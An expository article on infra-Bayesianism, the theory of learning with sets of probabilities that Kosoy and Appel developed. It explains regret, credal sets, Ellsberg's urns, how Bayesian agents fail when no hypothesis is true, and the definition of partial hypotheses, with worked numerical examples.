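# Infra-Bayesian learning: guarantees for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world

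## Background: agents, regret and sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of their surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, began publishing it under that name in 2020. Infra-Bayesianism is part of reinforcement learning theory, the study of how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards its actions bring. It takes its notion of belief from imprecise probability, an older field in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions.

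### An agent, its environment and its regret

The agent acts in rounds. In each round it picks an action, receives an observation, and computes a reward between 0 and 1 from the action and observation, using a rule it knows in advance. The number of rounds, T, is the horizon. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes this interaction with two standard functions. A policy, π, takes the history so far (every past action and observation) and gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment, θ, takes the history and the action just chosen and gives the probability of each possible observation. Together, π and θ determine the probability of each complete history, and therefore the expected total reward.

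The simplest interesting case is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the left lever pays 1 with probability 0.7, the right lever pays 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay nothing. The player does not know these probabilities and can learn about a lever only by pulling it, which uses up a round.

Regret measures how much reward the agent loses through this ignorance. It is the gap between a stated benchmark and the agent's total expected reward. For a bandit, the benchmark is usually the expected total of a player who knew the machine, here 0.7T. A player who alternates between the levers averages 0.6 per round, so the regret is 0.1T. A more sensible player might try each lever 50 times and then stay with whichever paid more often. The trial adds 10 units of regret, because the player pulls the worse lever 50 times and loses an average of 0.2 each time.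 In about two runs out of a hundred, the worse lever comes out ahead in the trial, and the player goes on losing 0.2 per round on average. Expected regret therefore still grows in proportion to T, but more slowly than with alternation. To make it grow more slowly than T, the player has to explore more as the horizon gets longer.

Kosoy's (2024) master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews the regret that well-designed policies achieve. On the scale of rewards used here, one standard algorithm keeps regret over T rounds below 4√(2T ln T) + 3 on every two-armed bandit with fixed payoff chances. This bound is about 0.17 per round at T = 10,000 and 0.02 per round at T = 1,000,000. For any policy and any horizon, there is also some two-armed bandit on which regret is at least √(2T)/20. Worst-case total regret therefore has to grow with T, so a policy should instead be required to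 have average regret per round that tends to zero.

### Priors, and what realizable means

A Bayesian agent starts with a class H of hypotheses, each a complete environment, and a prior ζ that assigns them weights summing to 1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. For example, the player might consider two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, the left lever wins with probability 0.7 and the right with probability 0.5, and in the second, these probabilities are swapped. One win on the left lever raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), about 0.58. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected total reward, averaged over the hypotheses with the prior weights ζ.

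A learning problem is realizable if the true environment, the one the agent actually faces, is exactly one of the agent's hypotheses. The slot machine can be arbitrarily noisy, and the problem is still realizable as long as some hypothesis has the right probabilities. But the condition is strict. Even if H contains every possible pair of fixed payoff chances, and is therefore infinite, it excludes a machine whose right lever pays more often after a run of losses, and a machine whose owner watches the player and adjusts the odds. On those machines the problem is non-realizable, and the usual theorems about Bayesian learners no longer apply.

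Adding hypotheses does not solve this problem for an agent that is smaller than its world. The agent has to compute with any hypothesis it uses, so each one must require less computation than the agent itself performs. As Diffractor and Vanessa (2020; the forum names of Appel and Kosoy) point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the world contains the agent and much else, possibly including more complex agents. No description that the agent can run could reproduce all of that. Self-reference adds a further difficulty. In an interview with Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy observed that nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own next action, because the agent might listen to the prediction and do the opposite. These arguments are informal and rule out only exact descriptions, so an approximate description might still serve the agent well.

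An agent in this position may still know some things about its world quite precisely. A single probability distribution can't express that knowledge and leave everything else open, because it assigns a probability to every event. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty to which someone assigns no probabilities at all.

### Ellsberg's urns

The standard illustration of Knightian uncertainty comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which discusses situations in which many reasonable people deliberately and consistently make choices that fit no assignment of probabilities. The axioms are Leonard Savage's conditions on rational preference, and anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) surveys the experiments and theories that the article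 prompted.

Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and the subject has to say what each of four bets is worth. Each bet pays 100 dollars if the ball from a particular urn is a particular color. Subjects usually value red and black equally within each urn, but value both bets on urn II below both bets on urn I.

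No prior produces that pattern. If a subject gives probability q to red in urn II, the bet on red is worth 100q dollars and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − q) dollars, assuming for simplicity that each extra dollar is worth the same. These values add up to 100 dollars whatever q is, and so do the values of the two bets on urn I. The bets on one urn therefore cannot both be worth less than the bets on the other. Kosoy notes that the argument does not need the symmetry between red and black.

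Now drop the demand for a single q. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used as a belief that does not choose among its members. With only two outcomes a distribution is just one number, the chance of red, so a credal set is an interval. For urn II take the interval from 0.5 − t to 0.5 + t, with t somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the credal set. For a credal set K and a quantity f,

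lower expectation of f = min over P in K of E_P[f].

The bet on red does worst when the chance of red is 0.5 − t, so its lower expectation is 100(0.5 − t) dollars. The bet on black has the same lower expectation, reached when the chance of red is 0.5 + t. With t = 0.1, each bet is worth 40 dollars, while a bet on urn I, whose credal set is the single point 0.5, is worth 50. This is the pattern Ellsberg described. With t = 0.5, the subject knows nothing about the mix of balls in the urn, and each bet is worth 0. The interval need not be symmetric around 0.5. If the subject learns that urn II holds at most 25 red balls, the interval for red runs from 0 to 0.25, so the bet on red is worth 0 and the bet on black is worth 75.

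An agent following the maximin rule chooses the option whose lower expectation of reward is highest. When t = 0.1, it will pay at most 40 dollars for either bet.

A maximin agent with a credal set behaves differently from an agent that believes in a single bad urn. An agent convinced that the chance of red is 0.4 would pay 60 for the bet on black. The maximin agent pays only 40 for each bet separately, but it values the two together at the full 100 because one of them is sure to win. No single distribution can reproduce these values, because the worst case depends on which bets the agent holds. A prior over the interval cannot reproduce them either. A uniform prior over the chances from 0.4 to 0.6 averages to exactly 0.5, so an agent placing one bet would treat urn II just like urn I. Filan asked Kosoy more generally why one should not just mix the distributions in the set, and she replied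 that any mixture makes definite predictions about what the agent meant to leave open.

Ellsberg's urns give evidence of how people choose, but they do not show that people are right to choose this way, and a Bayesian can call the pattern a mistake. The case for credal sets in learning theory is instead that an agent smaller than its world cannot give an exact probability distribution over it.

### Why closed and convex, and why a coin can help

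The definition requires a closed convex set, but this doesn't change what the maximin rule recommends. Suppose the subject knows that urn II holds either 40 or 60 red balls. The natural set has two members, 0.4 and 0.6, and making it convex adds every mixture of the two, which fills in the interval between them. For any fixed option, the expected reward under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected rewards, so it cannot fall below the smaller of them. Each option therefore keeps the same minimum, and the maximin rule gives the same recommendation. Closing a set adds its limit points. If the subject knows only that the chance of red exceeds 0.4, the expected value of the bet on red can be arbitrarily close to 40 dollars but has no minimum. Adding the point 0.4 supplies the minimum without changing any decision. Kosoy concludes that one might as well consider closed convex sets from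 the start.

Unlike a Bayesian agent, a maximin agent can gain by randomizing. Suppose the agent can have one of the two bets on urn II for free, with t = 0.1. Each bet has a lower expectation of 40. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, and the chance of drawing red is q, its expected winnings are half of 100q plus half of 100(1 − q), which is 50 for every q. The lower expectation of the coin toss is therefore 50, strictly better than either bet. The coin toss hedges between the bets because an urn that is bad for red is good for black. A Bayesian agent never gains this way, since the average of two expected rewards cannot exceed the larger one.

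This has the structure of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent moves first, and an opponent then picks the distribution in the credal set that is worst for the agent. Diffractor and Vanessa call this opponent Murphy. In the thesis, Kosoy says that the opponent need not exist and is a mathematical way to represent the agent's aversion to the part of its uncertainty that has no probabilities.

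The coin helps only if the composition of the urn does not depend on how the coin lands. If something in the world can read or bias the coin, the hedge may be worthless. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore work with deterministic policies and treat a random number generator as part of the environment. The agent can consult the generator but need not trust it. Randomized choice is still available as a special case, in which the agent's options are the probability distributions over its original actions and the coin is fair.

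### Where the framework comes from

Philosophers and statisticians have long used sets of probabilities. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), Isaac Levi represented a rational person's state of belief by a convex set of distributions, though his rule for choosing among actions was not simply maximin. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule, under the name maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. One of their axioms is close to the coin toss above: someone indifferent between two bets should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its present name. Walley interpreted the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price a person is sure to be willing to pay for it.

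Kosoy came to the subject from machine learning. She told Filan that she had only a vague idea of imprecise probability when she started, and that the main novelty of her work with Appel was to connect it with reinforcement learning. The earlier *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) concerns prediction without actions. In it, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For example, a model might require every second observation to repeat the one before it and place no constraint on the others. Kosoy proved that, given a countable collection of such models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every model in the collection that the actual process conforms to. She called the setting "partially realizable".

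The 2020 sequence added actions and rewards. It also replaced credal sets with a more general object, the infradistribution, because credal sets alone gave no satisfactory rule for updating on evidence. According to its introduction, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proofs and did the writing. A later note on the same page recommends that newcomers read Gelb (2025), *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, instead, because the 2020 sequence uses obsolete notation and was not written with teaching in mind. Brittany Gelb's five-part sequence sets out classical reinforcement learning, then rebuilds it with credal sets, and leaves the more general beliefs to the last part.

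## What Bayesian learning guarantees, and what happens when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian agent has strong guarantees when the true environment is in its hypothesis class H, an assumption called realizability. The proofs are short and show where this assumption is needed.

### Regret averaged over the prior

Write U(π, θ) for the expected total reward of policy π over T rounds in environment θ. The regret of π in θ, measured against a player who knows θ, is

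Reg(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

Bayesian regret, B, is the average of these regrets with the prior weights:

B(π) = Σ ζ(θ) Reg(π, θ), summed over θ in H.

The first term of each regret does not depend on π, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one with the highest average reward, which is the Bayes-optimal policy.

No regret can be negative, because nobody does better on average than the best policy for θ. Each term in the sum is therefore at most the whole sum, so ζ(θ) Reg(π, θ) ≤ B(π), and dividing by the prior weight gives

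Reg(π, θ) ≤ B(π)/ζ(θ).

If H holds ten equally likely hypotheses and B is 50, the regret in the true environment is at most 500, whichever of the ten it is. The weight ζ(θ) stays fixed as the horizon grows, so if B grows more slowly than T, the regret in θ does too. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) uses this to show that Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable class that is learnable at all, provided every hypothesis has positive weight. If some family of policies has average regret tending to zero on every hypothesis, its Bayesian regret per round tends to zero as well. The Bayes-optimal policies have Bayesian regret at least as low, and the bound carries the result back to each hypothesis. (Some classes are not learnable, because an early mistake can be irreversible.)

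An environment outside H has no weight, so regret there contributes nothing to B, and the bound, which divides by that weight, does not apply. The same post gives an example of how bad the result can be. Suppose action A always earns 1 and action B always earns 0. Each round also shows the agent a bit, and in every hypothesis the chance that the bit is 1 depends only on the action just taken. Suppose the agent's policy is to play B as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to A when the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis, the policy plays B fewer than three times on average, so its regret is below 3 at every horizon. But in an environment where the bits alternate forever, it earns nothing, and its regret is T.

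The post concedes that this policy looks contrived. A Bayes-optimal agent would avoid it if every hypothesis treated the bits as independent of the agent's actions and at least one gave every finite sequence positive probability. Switching from B to A would then always raise expected reward. This guarantee no longer holds when some hypotheses let actions influence observations. In a second example, action A again pays more, but the agent also earns reward for seeing 1s, although its actions don't affect the bits. The bits spell out, in Morse code, an offer of a long run of 1s if the agent plays B until a certain round. The agent complies, no 1s arrive, and a new message makes the same offer for a later round. With a suitable prior, the agent complies again. Each failure refutes only the hypothesis that this particular message was true, and the remaining hypotheses of that form still explain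 the messages far better than anything else in H. The agent can waste a fixed fraction of its lifetime this way. This requires an unusual prior, but the prior can still give every hypothesis positive weight, and the class can be learnable.

### Merging of opinions

Bayesian agents also have a guarantee about prediction. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two observers with different priors eventually agree, under a condition stated in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*. Let Q be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and let P be the agent's. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then with Q-probability 1, the two distributions over the entire future, conditional on the observations so far, become arbitrarily close. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the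 two distributions give to any event. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the condition as the observers agreeing on which events are possible.

An agent that gives the truth any positive weight meets this condition. Its distribution P is a mixture that includes ζ(θ) times the truth, so an event that is impossible under P is also impossible under the truth. For an agent that acts, the theorem covers only the observations its own policy produces. For example, a player who never pulls the right-hand lever can hold a false belief about it forever, even while predicting the left-hand lever perfectly.

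The condition is strict because it also applies to events that no finite number of observations can settle. An observer certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another certain that the probability is 0.51 agree about which finite sequences of tosses are possible, but they disagree about whether the long-run frequency of heads can be 0.51, and their predictions never merge.

The condition is also not always necessary for good short-term prediction. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of her 2025 sequence, Gelb considers an agent that believes a coin has some fixed bias and regards all biases as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2) (Laplace's rule). If the coin does have a fixed bias, this prediction converges to it, even though the agent gave no single bias positive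 weight. If the flips instead alternate between heads and tails, the prediction converges to 1/2, the fixed bias that best predicts this sequence. But if the flips come in blocks that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the prediction never converges. At the end of each block, the agent gives probability near 2/3 to the outcome it has just been seeing, and the next block contains only the other outcome. For example, after 15 flips it has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, and the next 16 flips are all heads. It keeps favoring tails for about the first third of that block.

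### The nearest hypothesis

When no hypothesis is true, the agent's posterior still has to go somewhere. Economists and statisticians call such a model misspecified. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) defines the term for an agent that acts: the model is misspecified unless a single hypothesis matches the true distribution of outcomes for every action. Robert Berk showed in 1966 where the posterior goes when observations are independent draws from one distribution. It concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to the truth in relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

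D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) ln(P(o)/Q(o)), summed over observations o.

Log loss is a standard penalty for predictions, equal to −ln q when the forecaster gave probability q to what then happened. The relative entropy D(P‖Q) is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with Q rather than P when the truth is P.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a heuristic argument for Berk's result with two hypotheses. Each observation multiplies the odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. By the law of large numbers, the log odds after n observations are about n × [D(P‖hypothesis 2) − D(P‖hypothesis 1)]. The hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy therefore eventually gets almost all the weight, even if the difference is small.

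Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, stress that such theorems need much stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for true models. When the agent acts, its actions also determine which data it sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), found that the posterior then concentrates on hypotheses that are nearly the closest given how often the agent has taken each action so far. The closest hypothesis can therefore keep changing if the agent's behavior does. The true process may also not produce independent draws. When Diffractor and Vanessa searched the literature in 2020, the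 best result they found for passive Bayesian inference without a true hypothesis was Cosma Shalizi's, which assumes that the true process is ergodic, meaning roughly that its long-run averages settle down, an assumption that Gelb's doubling blocks violate.

One guarantee survives without any assumption about the truth. A Bayesian agent predicts with the mixture P = Σ ζ(θ)θ, so the probability it gives to any sequence of observations is at least ζ(θ) times the probability that θ gives it. Taking logarithms,

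total log loss of the agent ≤ total log loss of θ + ln(1/ζ(θ)),

for every θ in H and every sequence. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of the better one by at most ln 2, about 0.69, however long the sequence runs.

### A good predictor that makes bad decisions

Suppose each round produces two bits, x and y. The agent guesses y before seeing either bit, and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Its guesses don't affect the bits. The bits are independent of each other, both in reality and under both of the agent's hypotheses, which start with equal weight.

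| | Chance that x = 1 | Chance that y = 1 | Expected log loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.018 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.529 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.472 |

Hypothesis 1 is exactly right about y but badly wrong about x, which adds 0.511 per round to its expected log loss. Hypothesis 2 is exactly right about x, and its large error about y adds 0.453 per round. Hypothesis 2 is therefore nearer to the truth by about 0.057 per round. After 100 rounds the expected log odds in its favor are 5.7, or odds of roughly 300 to 1.

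The agent starts guessing 0 once those odds pass 8 to 1, because its overall probability for y = 1 then falls below one half. From that point it earns 0.1 per round on average, when it could have earned 0.9 by always guessing 1 or 0.5 by tossing a coin. More data makes the agent's decisions worse. The agent still favors hypothesis 1 in about a third of runs after 100 rounds, in about one in twelve after 1,000, and in practically none after 10,000.

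The log loss guarantee holds throughout. The agent predicts the pair (x, y) almost as well as hypothesis 2 does, and better than hypothesis 1. But log loss counts errors about both bits, while the agent's reward depends only on y. The agent dropped hypothesis 1 for being wrong about x, even though it was right about y. A hypothesis that constrained y and left x open would have avoided this.

The nearest hypothesis does suit some tasks, which Grünwald and van Ommen call the tasks associated with a model. In linear regression with a fixed noise level, for instance, the nearest hypothesis also predicts with the smallest squared error. Even then a Bayesian can go wrong, because the posterior may fail to reach the nearest hypothesis. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest experiment, half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0). The others have x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y equal to zero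 plus noise. The best prediction is y = 0 everywhere, and the simplest model in the class makes it, but every model wrongly assumes that the noise is the same at all values of x. Given 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, standard Bayesian inference fitted a wiggly curve and predicted poorly. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex models. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), so that the assumption about noise held, Bayesian inference worked very well.

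That evidence comes from simulations. Grünwald and Langford had already proved a similar result in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, for the more artificial problem of learning to label examples 0 or 1. The agent's class contains one good classifier and infinitely many worse ones, which label easy examples correctly but do no better than chance on hard ones. In any finite sample, some bad classifier labels every example correctly by luck, and a standard prior gives it enough weight for its posterior probability to exceed the good one's. As the sample grows, that classifier eventually makes a mistake, but another lucky one takes its place. If the good classifier errs on 20 percent of examples, the Bayesian agent's error rate can stay near 36 percent however much data it sees.

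They also used log loss to prove a limit on the Bayesian's error rate. When the agent mislabels an example, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so each mistake adds at least ln 2 to its log loss. If the best classifier errs on 1 percent of examples, the Bayesian's average error rate cannot stay above about 8 percent. This limit applies only when the hypotheses predict nothing but the label. In the two-bit example they also predict x, and the agent can be wrong about y because its lower loss on x outweighs the extra loss on y.

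### Omega and the two questions

The two-bit example has no adversary, but Gelb's post also has a thought experiment in which the agent, Bob, faces one called Omega. There are two yes-no questions, each with probability 1/2 of having the answer yes. Omega chooses which one to ask, and Bob can then bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is very good at predicting both the true answers and Bob's bets.

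Bob is a Bayesian with a joint probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. He treats the four combinations of answers as equally likely and assumes that his bet doesn't affect the true answer. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob must give either yes or no a probability of at least one half. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, by betting on that answer. He would gain nothing by refusing, so he bets.

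Omega knows how Bob would answer each question. Both answers would be right with probability 1/4. Otherwise, at least one would be wrong, and Omega asks a question Bob would get wrong. Bob's actual expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475, a loss of 47.5 cents per round. Over further rounds, he might notice that the answer to Omega's questions tends to be no and switch his bets, but Omega predicts the switch, so he keeps losing. To expect a loss from both bets, Bob would have to believe that the true answer depends on which bet he makes. Gelb concludes that he must either accept this strange causal structure or go on losing.

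A second opponent, Ingrid, is an infra-Bayesian. Her belief is a credal set containing every distribution of the form Bob considered, with every possible way for Omega to choose. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, she loses 47.5 cents on average under one distribution in her set, where Omega asks the question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Any other pair of bets has a similar worst case. Refusing is worth zero under every distribution, so she refuses under the maximin rule.

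Bob's predicament is not a Dutch book in the strict sense, although Gelb calls it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the classical version, in which each bet is fair by the agent's own probabilities but together the bets lose money whatever happens. Bob wins in a quarter of the rounds, and Omega knows things he does not. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, use a weaker definition, in which the agent's expected payoff is negative in some state of the world and positive in none. Bob's case does not meet that definition either, because he wins for certain when both of his answers are right.

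Their theorems still help to locate Bob's mistake. They show that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule is safe from sure losses even if it has the wrong likelihoods, meaning the probabilities of the evidence in each state of the world, but that it needs the right ones to be safe from expected losses as well. Bob has the wrong probabilities for which question Omega will ask, given the true answers. His losses are therefore a reason to distrust his model rather than Bayes' rule, and the thought experiment is convincing only if agents like Bob cannot avoid such models. A Bayesian might object that Bob should be warned by the offer of a bet from someone so well informed. Bob could act on that warning if one of his hypotheses described Omega, but he cannot contain an exact model of Omega, because Omega's choices depend on an accurate prediction of Bob.

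A coin hidden from Omega would also help Bob. If he answers at random, he is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and he makes 5 cents a round on average. But as with Ellsberg's urns, only a maximin agent has a reason to prefer the coin. Ingrid would toss a coin she trusted and bet, but the thought experiment does not give her one, so she refuses to bet.

### How far Bayesian repairs go

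The simplest repair for the two-bit example is to give x and y separate priors. The agent then weighs 0.9 against 0.45 for y using only the evidence about y, and after 20 rounds the expected log odds for 0.9 correspond to more than 8,000 to 1. This solves the problem completely, even if the agent never finds a good model of x. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of the world to separate, and those parts have to be nearly independent. The repair does not help Bob, who already has the right probabilities for each question separately but is wrong about how the answers are related to Omega's choice.

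A more ambitious reply is to enlarge the prior until it includes everything computable. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior does this, giving more weight to processes that shorter programs can generate. There is good evidence that such a prior can learn a partial regularity. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every even-numbered bit is the same and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, possibly not even computable. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) proved that the probability Solomonoff's predictor gives to the correct value of the even bits tends to 1, even if no hypothesis in the prior is true. The paper left open whether the predictor also succeeds when the even bits take their usual value only with some fixed probability, such as 0.9. The post conjectures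 that it does, but is unsure whether an agent that chooses actions with such a prior would do equally well.

A prior this broad has two drawbacks. First, it can give the hypotheses it includes very small weights. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 100 bits long has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The total penalty in log loss is mild, about 69. In the regret bound B/ζ, however, the same weight becomes a factor of about 10³⁰, so the bound has no practical value at any realistic horizon, though the agent may do better than the bound. Second, no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that running it takes a halting oracle, a device that decides whether any given program stops, and none of the predictor's hypotheses contains one, so a world that includes such an agent is again outside its prior.

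One commenter on Gelb's post doubted that an agent must be able to compute its hypotheses in order to learn which is true. Suppose a hidden rule labels every graph either with the size of its largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to one another) or with the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no connections among them). Both are hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose its own graphs can identify the rule with one query, by submitting n points that are all connected to one another. The label is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied in the same thread, accepting the example but calling such cases contrived, and said it was extremely implausible that a class could be written down, feasible to learn, and broad enough to include an exact description of the universe. This is a judgment, not a theorem, but the clique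 example gives little reason to doubt it, because the learner there knew beforehand that one of two rules was exactly true.

Statisticians also try to repair the posterior by learning more slowly. A tempered posterior raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η before multiplying by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. In the regression experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chose η of about 0.4 from the data and predicted very well. Tempering helps there because a good hypothesis is available but the ordinary posterior fails to settle on it. In the two-bit example, tempering only delays the failure. The log odds shrink by the factor η but keep their sign, so with η = 0.4 the agent needs 2.5 times as many rounds to reach the same wrong conclusion. More generally, McLatchie and colleagues show in *Predictive performance of power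 posteriors* (2024) that when the posterior concentrates, changing η makes no difference to predictions in large samples. Choosing η is also difficult. One proposal is to pick the value whose predictions best resemble the observed data, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between values of η in a standard Gaussian regression model.

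The remaining replies change how the agent decides as well as how it learns. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026), the decision maker replaces the quantity it cares about with a more cautious version, using a parameter for its fear that the model is false. The two-bit example roughly shows what caution can achieve. Suppose the agent settles on hypothesis 2 but prepares for every distribution at least as close to that hypothesis, in relative entropy, as the truth is. Across those distributions, the chance that y is 1 ranges from about 0.035 to 0.9, so the best the agent can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin. That is much better than 0.1 but well below the 0.9 available to an agent that had kept what hypothesis 1 got right. Catonini and Lanzani cite a 2025 paper by Lanzani with a rule that guarantees a misspecified agent at least its maximin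 payoff and still learns the truth when the model is correct.

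## Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can constrain some observations and leave others open, unlike the hypotheses in the two-bit example. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. But only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may also react to what the robot did earlier.

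### The definition

A partial hypothesis, M, is a map from actions to credal sets. For each action a, the members of M(a) are probability distributions over observations. An environment θ satisfies M if, after every history h and for every action a,

θ(h, a) ∈ M(a),

where θ(h, a) is the distribution that the environment then uses for the next observation. If every M(a) contains just one distribution, M is an ordinary hypothesis with fixed probabilities, like those for the slot machine.

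Suppose M requires the left lever of a slot machine to pay with a chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and leaves the right lever open. A machine satisfies M if its left lever always pays with chance 0.7, if the chance alternates between 0.6 and 0.8, or if the owner lowers it to 0.6 after every win. A machine whose chance drops to 0.5 after ten wins in a row violates M, even if its long-run average stays near 0.7. M therefore allows more than a fixed, unknown chance between 0.6 and 0.8. In each round, the environment can use any distribution in M(a), and its choice can depend on the whole past and on the action the agent has just taken.

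The promised value of M is the highest expected reward per round that an agent knowing M could secure against every environment satisfying it:

V(M) = max over a of min over P in M(a) of E_P[r(a, o)],

where r(a, o) is the reward for action a and observation o. The formula fits the description for two reasons. An agent that always plays the maximizing action expects at least V(M) in every round. And one environment satisfying M answers each action with the worst distribution in its credal set, so no policy can expect more than V(M) per round there. In the lever example, V(M) is 0.6, because the right lever might never pay. (Infra-regret, the measure used in the main guarantee, is the shortfall from T times V(M).)

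Because the environment can respond to the current action, tossing a coin may not help the agent with Ellsberg's second urn. Suppose the only actions are betting on red and betting on black, and M allows any chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6. In one environment that satisfies M, the chance of red is 0.4 whenever the agent bets on red and 0.6 whenever it bets on black. An agent that privately tosses a coin to choose its bet still wins only 40 percent of the time. A designer who trusts the coin can add a third action, "let the coin choose," whose credal set contains only distributions in which the coin is fair and independent of the ball. This raises the promised value to 0.5.

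### Two levels of uncertainty

An infra-Bayesian agent does not know which hypotheses in its class H the environment satisfies, and it can learn about this from experience. It also does not know which distribution in M(a) the environment will use next, but it assigns no probabilities to that choice. Kosoy described the combination to Filan as an expectation over hypotheses with a minimum inside each one. Write L(π, M) for the lowest expected total reward of policy π in any environment satisfying M. With prior weights ζ, the agent picks the policy that maximizes

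Σ ζ(M) L(π, M), summed over M in H.

Having two hypotheses is different from having one hypothesis that allows both possibilities. Suppose that in each of T rounds the agent guesses a bit, then sees it, and earns 1 if the guess was right. Hypothesis M₀ requires every bit to be 0, M₁ requires every bit to be 1, and each has weight 1/2. A policy that guesses 0 in the first round and then repeats the last bit seen earns T under M₀ and T − 1 under M₁, so its value, averaged over the two hypotheses, is T − 1/2.

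Now suppose a single hypothesis replaces the pair and allows either bit in every round. Its credal set must be convex, so it contains every distribution over the two bits. An environment that always produces the opposite of the agent's guess satisfies this hypothesis, so the policy is worth 0. Past bits don't help, because the next bit can still be either one.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a small infra-Bayesian agent that can combine beliefs in two ways. A classical mixture averages them with weights, as in the formula above. A Knightian mixture pools them without weights, and a policy's value is its worst result across the pool. Pooling M₀ and M₁ as beliefs about the whole sequence gives the policy a value of T − 1, only slightly worse than the weighted average, because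 the bit never changes and one observation reveals it. The loss is much larger when the bit can change every round.

The weights ζ are better understood as the importance given to the agent's performance under each hypothesis than as probabilities that the hypotheses are true. A Bayesian's weights can be probabilities because the hypotheses exclude one another, but an environment can satisfy several partial hypotheses at once.

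### Why not average over the set?

A Bayesian could try to express the same ignorance with a mixture of the distributions in the credal set. One of the properties that Diffractor and Vanessa use to motivate the theory is that every other bit is 0. Suppose M requires this of the even-numbered bits and leaves the odd-numbered bits open. A natural mixture treats the odd bits as independent tosses of a fair coin. It therefore assigns a probability of more than 99.99 percent to between 48 and 52 percent of the first 10,000 odd bits being 1, whereas M does not constrain those bits.

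Filan (2022), in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, asked what an agent would lose by using such a mixture, and suggested a case in which only a third of the odd bits are 1. Kosoy replied that the agent might then have the correct hypothesis about the even bits and still fail to learn it, because none of its hypotheses fits the odd bits. She added that when the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions, it is unclear what averaging over a convex set means.

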